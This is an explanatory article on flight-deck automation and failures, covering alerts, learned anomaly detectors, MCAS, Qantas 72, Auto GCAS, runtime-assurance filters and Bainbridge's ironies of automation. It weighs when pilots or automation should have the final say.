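One failure can also cause many others. If a generator fails, everything it powers may produce its own message. Airbus displays therefore mark the original failure and separately list the systems that stopped because of it. This works best when the designers foresaw the chain of failures. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst, and fragments cut wiring and pipes across the aircraft. Dozens of messages appeared, and the five pilots in the cockpit needed about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures. They later landed safely. The display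 could put the messages in order, but it couldn't determine the condition of the whole aircraft.

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the FAA, cites research showing that alerting systems on newer aircraft don't always work better than those on older ones. A faulty sensor is particularly difficult because it may feed several warnings at once. In June 2019 a British Airways Boeing 747 had unreliable airspeed readings while its stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, was operating. AeroInside's *British Airways B744 near London on Jun 9th 2019, unreliable airspeed* reports that Boeing planned to add stall warnings to the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

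A case from July 2026 appears similar. *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, from the French investigation agency BEA, gives preliminary information about an air data failure that triggered a stall warning on approach to Heathrow. The crew flew on in alternate law, got a second stall warning at 3,000 feet and landed safely.

### Faults nobody listed

An alert exists only if a designer anticipated the fault or one of its symptoms. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of the FAA and industry, reported that operators were worried about a growing number of failures with no procedure. Aircraft systems now share so much data that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of failures. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had an in-flight upset because software used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. An earlier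 check had caught the fault, but a later step did not use the result.

Chandra and colleagues describe a classification of emergencies from 1979 research on military pilots. In a predictable emergency, the signs point clearly to one fault, and the pilot carries out a practised response. In a partly predictable one, the signs are ambiguous or several faults combine, so the pilot has to choose between procedures. An unpredictable emergency has no ready procedure and its signs may be misleading, so the pilot has to combine knowledge of several systems to work out what is happening. Software can handle much of the first kind, but the third still depends heavily on people.

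Designers and regulators rely on pilots for smaller checks as well. The working group notes that some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and pilots are expected to check them against a chart. Regulators may accept less precise equipment if the crew checks its output, for example by confirming the aircraft's position on a map before take-off.

An autopilot can hide a fault by compensating for it. If one wing becomes heavier, the autopilot holds the aircraft level by moving the controls further, and the pilots see nothing unusual until it runs out of movement. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, propose showing the crew how much is left. For a control at position u with a maximum of u_max, the remaining share is

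c = 1 − |u| ÷ u_max

If the autopilot is using 80% of the available movement, c is 0.2. In their simulations, the pilot used c to judge when to take over or give the autopilot new settings, and the aircraft followed its intended path more closely. The participants were one airline pilot and several trained students, so the result is preliminary. Eraslan and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising an anomaly and autopilots better at responding fast. The Lufthansa 1829 incident partly supports this, since people eventually identified the frozen vanes, but they needed nearly an hour and help from the ground.

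### How often crews deal with malfunctions

The working group's best-known figure is that malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights. It comes from observers in cockpits, who recorded problems and how crews handled them on more than 9,000 flights worldwide. The group also studied 26 accidents and 734 incident reports, mostly from pilots. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2014), it interviewed 11 operators, six aircraft manufacturers and a training organisation.

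Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed and a factor in 15% of the accidents (about four of the 26). The group describes these incidents as cases where the pilots successfully dealt with the malfunction. The incidents and accidents were selected separately, so comparing their percentages doesn't show how often crews successfully handle serious malfunctions.

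NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook used the 20% figure in 2019 to argue that safety research pays too much attention to human error. Applied to a decade of airline flying, the figure implies that crews dealt with malfunctions on tens of millions of flights. Human error contributed to a few hundred accidents in the same period. The researchers are right that accident statistics leave out successful work. The working group had also complained that investigators and airlines rarely record what pilots do well.

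But the comparison doesn't show how many accidents the pilots prevented. Many malfunctions would have been harmless even if the crew had done nothing, and the observers couldn't see what would have happened without a pilot. The 20% figure also doesn't show whether the crew or the equipment detected the problem. When an amber message reports a failed pump and the crew completes the checklist, the equipment has detected the fault. To measure how much human detection adds, researchers would need to count the faults that crews noticed before any alert or without one.

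### When crews miss or misread a fault

Crews do worse when they have to make the diagnosis themselves. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which 16 Boeing 737 pilots looked at a poster of a cockpit while an experimenter described the signs of five failures, none of which had its own indicator light. The pilots had trouble identifying the cause and choosing the right procedure. The sounds and movement of a real cockpit could have helped them, though its stress could have made the task harder. In a simulator study of general aviation pilots, an autopilot fault that changed the pitch by only 0.2 degrees per second was harder to diagnose than faults that rolled the aircraft.

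In another study in the review, researchers examined 107 voluntary reports of emergencies and abnormal situations and judged that crews had handled only about a quarter of them well. Pilots did well in emergencies they had trained for but often felt unprepared for the ones that occurred. People may be more likely to report a flight that went badly, so the one-quarter figure probably understates how well crews usually do.

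Misdiagnosing a fault can be fatal. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Cyprus without pressurising its cabin. A horn sounded to warn the crew, but the designers had used the same horn to warn of a wrong take-off setting on the ground, and the crew thought that was the problem. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic with a blocked speed sensor on the captain's side. The captain noticed on the runway that his airspeed indicator wasn't working but continued the takeoff. During the climb the indicator began to show a speed far above the true one, and the autopilot, which used the same data, raised the nose to slow down. The crew got an overspeed warning and then a stall warning. The co-pilot's indicator and the standby instrument showed the true, low speed, so a majority vote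 among the three would have given the correct speed. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Blocked speed sensors also set off the events that led to the crash of Air France 447 in 2009, as did a faulty angle-of-attack sensor in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Better design can reduce crew errors in responding to failures. A study of 476 accidents between 1990 and 2000, also in the review by Chandra and colleagues, found that crews responded inappropriately to failures in 25% of cases on the oldest aircraft and 4% on the newest. However, the study counted a response as inappropriate if the crew followed their airline's procedure and it differed from the manufacturer's.

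### Learning what normal looks like

Engineers can train a model on normal flights and have it flag whatever looks different, without listing faults in advance. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. A model trained only on normal flights should reconstruct data from unusual ones poorly, so a large error triggers an alarm. In principle, this could catch faults that no designer thought of.

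Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, tested this on bleed air system data from 71,451 flights by four types of airliner. The bleed air system supplies compressed air to the cabin and other equipment. They treated the last 100 flights before each confirmed fault as the period when a warning would be useful, and set each model's alarm threshold so that it flagged 10% of those flights. They then measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

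The best model trained only on normal flights averaged 23% precision. About 19% of flights came shortly before a fault, so flagging flights at random would do almost as well. The best model trained on labelled examples of faults averaged 60%, ranging from 29% for a compressor fault on the Boeing 787 to 100% for a sensing-line fault on the A320. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers split the flights before each fault by date into training and test sets. The models were therefore trained on early signs of the same faults they were later tested on, often on the same aircraft.

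False alarms would be a bigger problem in an ordinary fleet, where faults are rarer. If the 60% average is treated as a single result, the best model caught about 1,331 pre-fault flights and wrongly flagged about 887 of the 58,141 normal ones, or 1.5%. If only one flight in a hundred came before a fault, 10,000 flights would produce 10 correct alarms and about 150 false ones, so only 6% of alarms would be correct.

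Weak signs of a fault are hard to pick out because normal flying varies a lot. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of light aircraft, attributes much of this variation to weather, pilots' handling and the type of flight. These aircraft also carry only basic sensors.

Learned detectors can also flag unusual flying. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues at NASA, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on recordings of airliners approaching to land. The best models found about 85% of approaches with late flap settings, and about 60% of their alarms were correct. But no model found more than 9% of the speed anomalies, even though airspeed was among the inputs. A detector can therefore be good at finding one kind of anomaly and still miss nearly all of another, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a flight is normal.

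These methods are easier to test on drones, because researchers can damage parts deliberately. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares ways of detecting chipped propeller blades. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the damage, the best method gave false alarms on 20.4% of the healthy data, and an autoencoder on 41.9%. When the threshold was set to catch 95%, the best method's false alarm rate rose to 69.4%.

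*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* considers the 20.4% false alarm rate acceptable because missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which uses simulated engine data, makes a similar argument for maintenance, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection. This reasoning works on the ground, but in the cockpit a false alarm may prompt the crew to respond to a fault that doesn't exist.

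The two airline studies analysed recordings after the flights had ended, but some researchers are working on detection during flight. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines learned rules with a model of normal behaviour and tests the combination on simulated missions with stuck sensors and engine failures. Running a large model in real time on an aircraft's own computer is still difficult, according to *LiteInception*. Airliners can already send selected readings to the ground in flight, as the Lufthansa aircraft did, so an airline could run a detector there and have an engineer check each alarm before contacting the crew. That would suit a slowly developing fault, but it would have taken too long to help in the first minute of that descent.

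## Who should have the last word, the pilot or the automation?

Pilots can switch off or overpower most of an aircraft's automation, and on some aircraft the automation can also limit or replace a pilot's command. US law gives the pilot in command final authority, but this authority helps little if the pilot has two seconds to work out what a computer is doing and how to stop it.

### How a pilot overrules the automation

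The simplest way to override automation is with a switch. US rules for airliners require an autopilot disconnect button on each pilot's controls, so either pilot can press it without letting go of the controls. The Boeing 737 also has two cutout switches between the pilots that stop the electric motor moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that sets how strongly the aircraft tends to pitch up or down.

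A pilot can also override the automation by force. Eraslan and colleagues describe shared controls that the person and the automation both push, and the person wins by pushing harder. This suits a startled pilot, who doesn't have to remember a switch, but it can fail if the automation also controls something other than the shared control. In 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode on approach to Nagoya, Japan. He pushed the control column forward to keep descending, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. On that aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. The nose rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

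Designers of envelope protection face a similar choice between soft limits, which the pilot can override, and hard limits, which the pilot cannot. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel resists a bank beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can hold the bank by applying more force. On most modern Airbus aircraft, holding the stick fully to one side produces a bank of at most 67 degrees, and pulling it fully back produces at most 2.5 g.

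A hard limit can cost height in an emergency. Pulling out of a dive at angle γ and speed V, with a load of n g, uses up roughly this much height:

V² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ (g × (n − 1))

Pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second takes about 570 metres of height at 2.5 g and 340 metres at 3.5 g. An airliner's structure must withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g without breaking. A pilot about to hit a mountain would accept a bent wing to save 230 metres of height, but can make that choice only if the automation's load limit is soft, meaning the pilot can override it.

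But a soft limit also lets a pilot override the automation when it is right. In 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed towards a stall near Buffalo, New York, and the captain wrongly pulled back on the control column. The aircraft had a stick pusher, a device that forces the column forward to prevent a stall. The captain overpowered it, and the crash killed 50 people.

Pilots can indirectly disable even hard limits. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 stopped a false nose-down command by switching off an air data unit, though they needed 55 minutes to find that solution.

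### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, describes how one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values at 12:40 local time.

The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. Warnings that the aircraft was too slow (stall) and too fast (overspeed) sounded on and off, although both could hardly be right at once. The captain saw his speed and altitude readings fluctuating, so he stopped trusting them and flew by the standby instruments and the co-pilot's display. But none of the messages indicated that the bad data could affect the flight controls.

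Two minutes after the fault began, the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally. It lost 690 feet before he brought it back to its cruising height. The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

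The flight control computers normally averaged the angle of attack from units 1 and 2, after comparing both with unit 3. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single spike to pass. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

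On Lufthansa flight 1829, two of the three sensors were wrong, so comparing them was bound to mislead. In this case, two of the three units were right throughout, but a timing flaw let the false value through, which shows that having three sources helps only if the software compares them continuously.

No override could have prevented the first drop, because the command lasted less than two seconds and the injuries would have happened before a pilot found the right switch. Airbus fixed the problem by redesigning how the computers process angle-of-attack data. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. It is somewhat reassuring that the protection system met the standard, but the standard still allows events like this.

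### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward than on the previous model. According to the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as near a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack to restore the required feel.

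Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The original software relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the pilot countered with the electric trim switches on the control wheel and the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling. The most instinctive override therefore no longer worked, and most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

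NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which a faulty sensor set it off.

The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker warned of a stall throughout the flight, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After trimming against MCAS several times, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

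The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. They repeatedly countered the nose-down trim but did not use the cutout switches. When they extended the flaps, MCAS was disabled for almost two minutes, but they probably didn't know why the trouble had stopped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They didn't fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

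The FAA then ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information when their left sensor failed on 10 March 2019. They used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The switches had also disabled the pilots' electric trim. Turning the trim wheel by hand gets harder as speed increases, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. Recorded data suggests they turned the electric trim back on about 32 seconds before impact. They made two short nose-up inputs, and MCAS activated five seconds later. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

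The same switches were available on all three flights. The Flight 610 crew never realized that the switches would solve the problem. The Ethiopian crew did, but too late to regain control with the strength and time they had left. The first crew succeeded because they used the switches while they could still trim the aircraft by hand.

### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the failed sensor that might cause it. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore didn't have to cope with the stick shaker and conflicting displays that the accident crews faced. On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", two classes below catastrophic.

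According to House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020), federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS had moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and had finished moving it after ten. CBS News reports that the slow response was recorded in six internal documents but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

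One slow response in a test doesn't show how long most pilots would take, but it should have led Boeing to test more pilots, with all the warnings sounding, before relying on the crew as the main protection against a faulty sensor.

The redesigned software changes what happens before a pilot reacts:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
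- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabiliser has moved too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone.
- A separate monitor compares the flight control computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands.

MCAS can stay off when its two sensors disagree, even if the faulty one can't be identified, because the aircraft remains controllable without MCAS. The FAA also required new training and procedures, and required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

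Boeing's *737 Updates* assures readers that pilots can still override MCAS at any time, but they could also do that in 2018. The limits on what MCAS can do in the seconds before an override matter much more than the ability to override it.

### When the aircraft pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls.

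The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare that path with the ground ahead plus a safety buffer. It intervenes only when the path barely clears the buffer, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at 5 g.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots with its wings level, losing 380 feet of height per second. A 5 g pull-out uses about 600 feet by the earlier formula. If the controls take a second to respond, the system has to act about 980 feet above the buffer, less than three seconds before the aircraft would reach it. If the aircraft were upside down, the system would have to act earlier to allow time to roll upright.

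The designers ranked three aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last looks odd, but a system that kept interrupting pilots during low flying would soon be switched off by those pilots and would then save nobody. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, explain that doing no harm includes not injuring the pilot or overstressing the aircraft, and allowing the pilot to intervene. They also define an intervention that isn't a nuisance:

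smallest gap between aircraft and terrain = height of the buffer

At least one control must also be at its permitted maximum until the closest point. The system acted too early if the aircraft clears the buffer by 300 feet, or if it pulled gently when it could have waited and pulled harder. The paper's own design, which is not the one in service, recovered from 849 of 850 simulated dives.

In 103 Air Force test flights, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures, according to Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. One of those pilots was a student who blacked out during a hard turn in Arizona. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed, an aircraft travels 8,760 feet in eight seconds. Total incapacitation after such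 a blackout lasts 28 seconds, according to research that Altunkaya and Özkol cite.

Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and has an interest in its reputation, but it is hard to explain how aircraft pulled out of dives while their pilots were unconscious unless the system worked. The count of saves doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent or recoveries that pilots found unnecessary. The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, dates the system's introduction on the F-35 to 2019. Other forces also seem convinced that it works. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will start fitting it to two more types, and Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

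The pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick. The switch doesn't reduce protection when the system is needed most, because an unconscious pilot can't press it. However, a conscious but disoriented pilot could cancel a correct recovery.

### Emergency autoland

Some business and light aircraft can now land without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, starts when someone presses a guarded button or when the system detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and stops the engines. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it and fly by hand.

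Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically because of the low cabin pressure. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

Automated radio calls reported an incapacitated pilot, but the operator later explained that both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. The landing therefore shows that Autoland can handle a real flight from activation to a stop, but not that the aircraft would have crashed without it. The pilots' choice was sensible, since lack of oxygen can impair people before they notice it. On the Helios flight of 2005, the autopilot kept flying the planned route after the crew lost consciousness, until the fuel ran out.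 Autoland could have landed that kind of flight while it still had fuel.

### Switching to a backup or filtering the command

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor corrects or replaces the commands of a controller that isn't fully trusted, in this case the pilot. Engineers also want to use runtime assurance with neural networks, whose behaviour they can't check in every situation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) note in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that demonstrating the safety of an autonomous controller by testing alone could take hundreds of billions of hours. A monitor that only has to keep the aircraft out of danger is much simpler to check.

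In the switching form, the controller flies until the aircraft gets close to a limit, and then a planned backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The controller resumes when the danger has passed. Some designs stay with the backup until set conditions are met, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

In the filtering form, the monitor changes the command as little as possible. If the controller requests u_requested, the filter solves this problem many times a second:

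choose u to minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to B(x, u) ≥ 0

Here x is the aircraft's state, including its position and speed, and u is the command. The condition B is called a barrier condition:

B(x, u) = ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x))

The function h measures the safety margin and is zero at the limit, and ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under the command u. The function α is also zero at the limit and increases with the margin. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as the aircraft nears the limit, and not at all once it gets there.

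Suppose a drone can change its vertical speed almost instantly and must stay above a certain height. Let h be its distance above that floor in feet, and let α(h) be 0.1 × h. At 1,000 feet above the floor, the drone may descend at up to 100 feet per second, so the filter passes a request to descend at 60 unchanged. At 300 feet the limit is 30, so the filter replaces 60 with 30, the closest permitted value. At the floor the filter allows no descent, and it never restricts a climb.

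A fighter descending at 100 feet per second needs about 310 feet to level off with an upward acceleration of half a g. The margin must therefore be the distance above the floor minus this stopping distance. Otherwise the filter could let the aircraft into a position from which no command could keep it above the floor. Finding a suitable h is the hard part when there are several limits and a realistic aircraft.

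The proof about the filter, like the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, assumes that the measurements are correct. The protections on Qantas 72 acted on false measurements, so the filter still needs reliable sensors even with a proof.

### Guardrails on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a simpler filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. The US Air Force Test Pilot School made five flights with 14 test points at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Human pilots tried to break the limits.

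Their system, Guardrails, doesn't solve an optimisation problem. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin h along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup:

u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

β sets how early the system intervenes. When β × h is 2.3, the backup has a weight of 10%. At 0.7 it has half, and at zero it has full control. If the pilot requests 0 g to push the nose down and the backup requests 1 g, equal weights give 0.5 g.

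| Limit tested | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed inside, with some bouncing near the limits |
| A vertical boundary, or geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned and flew along the boundary |
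| All three, with no altitude ceiling | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Kept the height and boundary limits, with small excesses in g |

The system met its goals on all 14 test points. The small excesses in g came from its simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. The bouncing occurred because the pilot and the backup shared control. As the aircraft neared a limit, the backup's share grew and it steered the aircraft away, after which the pilot regained a larger share and steered back. Giving the pilot less authority near the limit would smooth out the bouncing, but the researchers chose not to. The pilot always kept some control in the altitude test, but had almost none near the geofence, where λ was close to 1.

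The limits can also conflict. In one run the pilot reached the altitude floor and pulled hard, and Guardrails capped the pull at 4 g. This was acceptable because the floor was an imaginary one at 18,700 feet, but if it were real ground, a designer would have to decide whether to let the pilot exceed the g limit to avoid a crash.

The five flights showed for the first time that this kind of filter works on a full-size jet, but they are too few to show how often it would fail. The model does not account for wind, and the jet lost speed quickly in some manoeuvres. Singletary also runs a company that develops such systems. The supervised pilots were human, so the flights are only indirect evidence of how Guardrails would handle a neural network.

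Even in these tests, people had the last word. The pilot ended one run by taking over from Guardrails. In Hobbs and colleagues' planned test of a neural network, the filter corrects the network, the aircraft's own safety limits can disconnect both, and a safety pilot can take control at any time.

### Information, time and irreversible mistakes

People who think the pilot should have the last word argue that a pilot can notice what the designers left out. The Qantas captain distrusted his readings before the flight controls acted on them, and the first Lion Air crew stopped a system they had never heard of. The pilot is also legally responsible, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for an aircraft they can't control.

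The case for letting automation override the pilot rests on situations where the pilot is unconscious, mistaken or too slow. It is strongest where the automation needs little information to act correctly. Auto GCAS, for example, relies on the location of the ground and the aircraft's flight path, which an unconscious pilot in a steep dive cannot track.

| Case | Better information | Time available | Mistake to avoid |
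|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | The crew | Under two seconds once the nose dropped | Acting on one bad source |
| Lion Air 610 | The crew, if they compared both sides | Minutes, under constant warnings | Letting MCAS repeat |
| Colgan Air | The stick pusher | Seconds | Overpowering it |
| F-16 blackout | Auto GCAS | Seconds | Waiting for the pilot |
| King Air | Both adequate | Many minutes | Relying on pilots short of oxygen |

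Better information doesn't always justify the last word. The Qantas crew had it, but not the time to use it. For an automatic intervention that the pilot can cancel, the trade-off looks like this. Let p be the share of interventions that are wrong, a the chance that the pilot cancels a wrong one in time, and b the chance that the pilot cancels a correct one. F is the harm from a wrong intervention and M the harm from cancelling a correct one. The cancel switch is worth having if

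p × a × F > (1 − p) × b × M

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one intervention in 20 is wrong, that either mistake would destroy the aircraft (F = M = 1), and that pilots cancel 1% of correct interventions. If pilots have time to catch half of the wrong ones, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.0095, so the switch helps. If they have only two seconds and catch a tenth of them, the left side falls to 0.005 and the switch does more harm than good.

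Designers can respond to that second result without removing the switch. They can make wrong interventions rarer by checking independent sensors, and less harmful by limiting how far the automation can move the controls. The MCAS redesign included both measures. Even a short intervention can injure passengers, as happened on Qantas 72, so the limit has to apply to force as well as duration.

For most systems, the automation should act first when waiting for a person would probably be fatal, and the pilot should be able to cancel. An autopilot that flies TCAS advisories works this way. When there is time to think, the pilot should decide first. In both cases the manufacturer has to design for how pilots actually behave, which the FAA makes part of the manufacturer's responsibility for a safe system.

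The hardest case is a pilot who means to crash. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A ground avoidance system might have stopped him, but only if he couldn't cancel it. But in 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger saved everyone on another A320 by landing it on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. A system that he couldn't cancel might have treated the river as terrain and tried to pull up without the power to climb. Designers could make an exception for engine failure, but a pilot who meant to crash could trigger it by shutting the engines down. Pilots should keep the cancel switch until a system can reliably tell a deliberate crash from an emergency landing.

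## How quickly can a person take back control?

A pilot can have a hand on the controls a second after a warning sounds but still need minutes to find out what is wrong. The aircraft keeps moving during that time, so the outcome of a takeover usually depends on how long the pilot takes to identify the problem.

### From the first action to the right one

A pilot taking back control goes through six steps: noticing a change, looking at the right instruments, understanding them, choosing a response, acting and stabilising the aircraft. An alarm can cut the time it takes to notice a change to about a second. The time it takes to understand the instruments varies far more, from almost none if the pilot has practised the fault to most of an hour for the crew of Lufthansa flight 1829.

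Experimenters often time the first movement of the controls because it is easy to record. But a pilot can move the controls before understanding the problem, and then has to notice and undo any mistake with the aircraft in a worse state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot who reacts after two seconds picks the right response 60% of the time, while one who spends five more seconds on the instruments picks it 95% of the time. Correcting a mistake takes either pilot another ten seconds. If the right response must come within ten seconds, the quick pilot fails 40% of the time and the careful one 5%. If it must come within five, the quick pilot still fails 40% of the time, but the careful one always fails because responding takes seven seconds.

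Pausing to think is good advice at cruising altitude but can be terrible advice near the ground, where a pilot may have only seconds to respond during a camera-guided landing. An assumed reaction time, such as Boeing's four seconds for MCAS, is hard to interpret unless the manufacturer states which step of the pilot's response it covers.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation of why takeovers go badly comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument fits the cockpit well. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought that automation makes them worse at both.

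People take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, yet they have had less practice than someone who controls the process all day. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. In manually run plants, they used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

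She cited evidence that even motivated people can monitor effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. She also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing it properly. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

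Automation can be worth having even if all of this is true. Suppose it cuts the number of problems a pilot has to fix from 100 to one, but raises the chance of failing to fix each one from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The expected number of failures drops from 0.1 to 0.02. Bainbridge's argument explains why the remaining takeovers are hard, but it doesn't settle whether there should be more of them.

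### Attention, skill and surprise

The half-hour limit goes back to research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

A cockpit is more varied than a blank dial, and Casner and Schooler's *Vigilance Impossible* (2015) found no steady decline over time when airline pilots did routine monitoring on a simulated flight. The pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, mostly when it did no harm but sometimes when it did. So Bainbridge was probably wrong to treat half an hour as a limit that applies everywhere, but right that people monitor unreliably.

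Reliable automation seems to make this worse. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers who weren't airline pilots steer and manage fuel in a simple simulation while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing.

Evidence for the common complaint that pilots have forgotten how to fly is mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. For some tasks, the pilots had no autopilot, guidance bars or map. The researchers measured the share of tasks with at least one significant deviation or error, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

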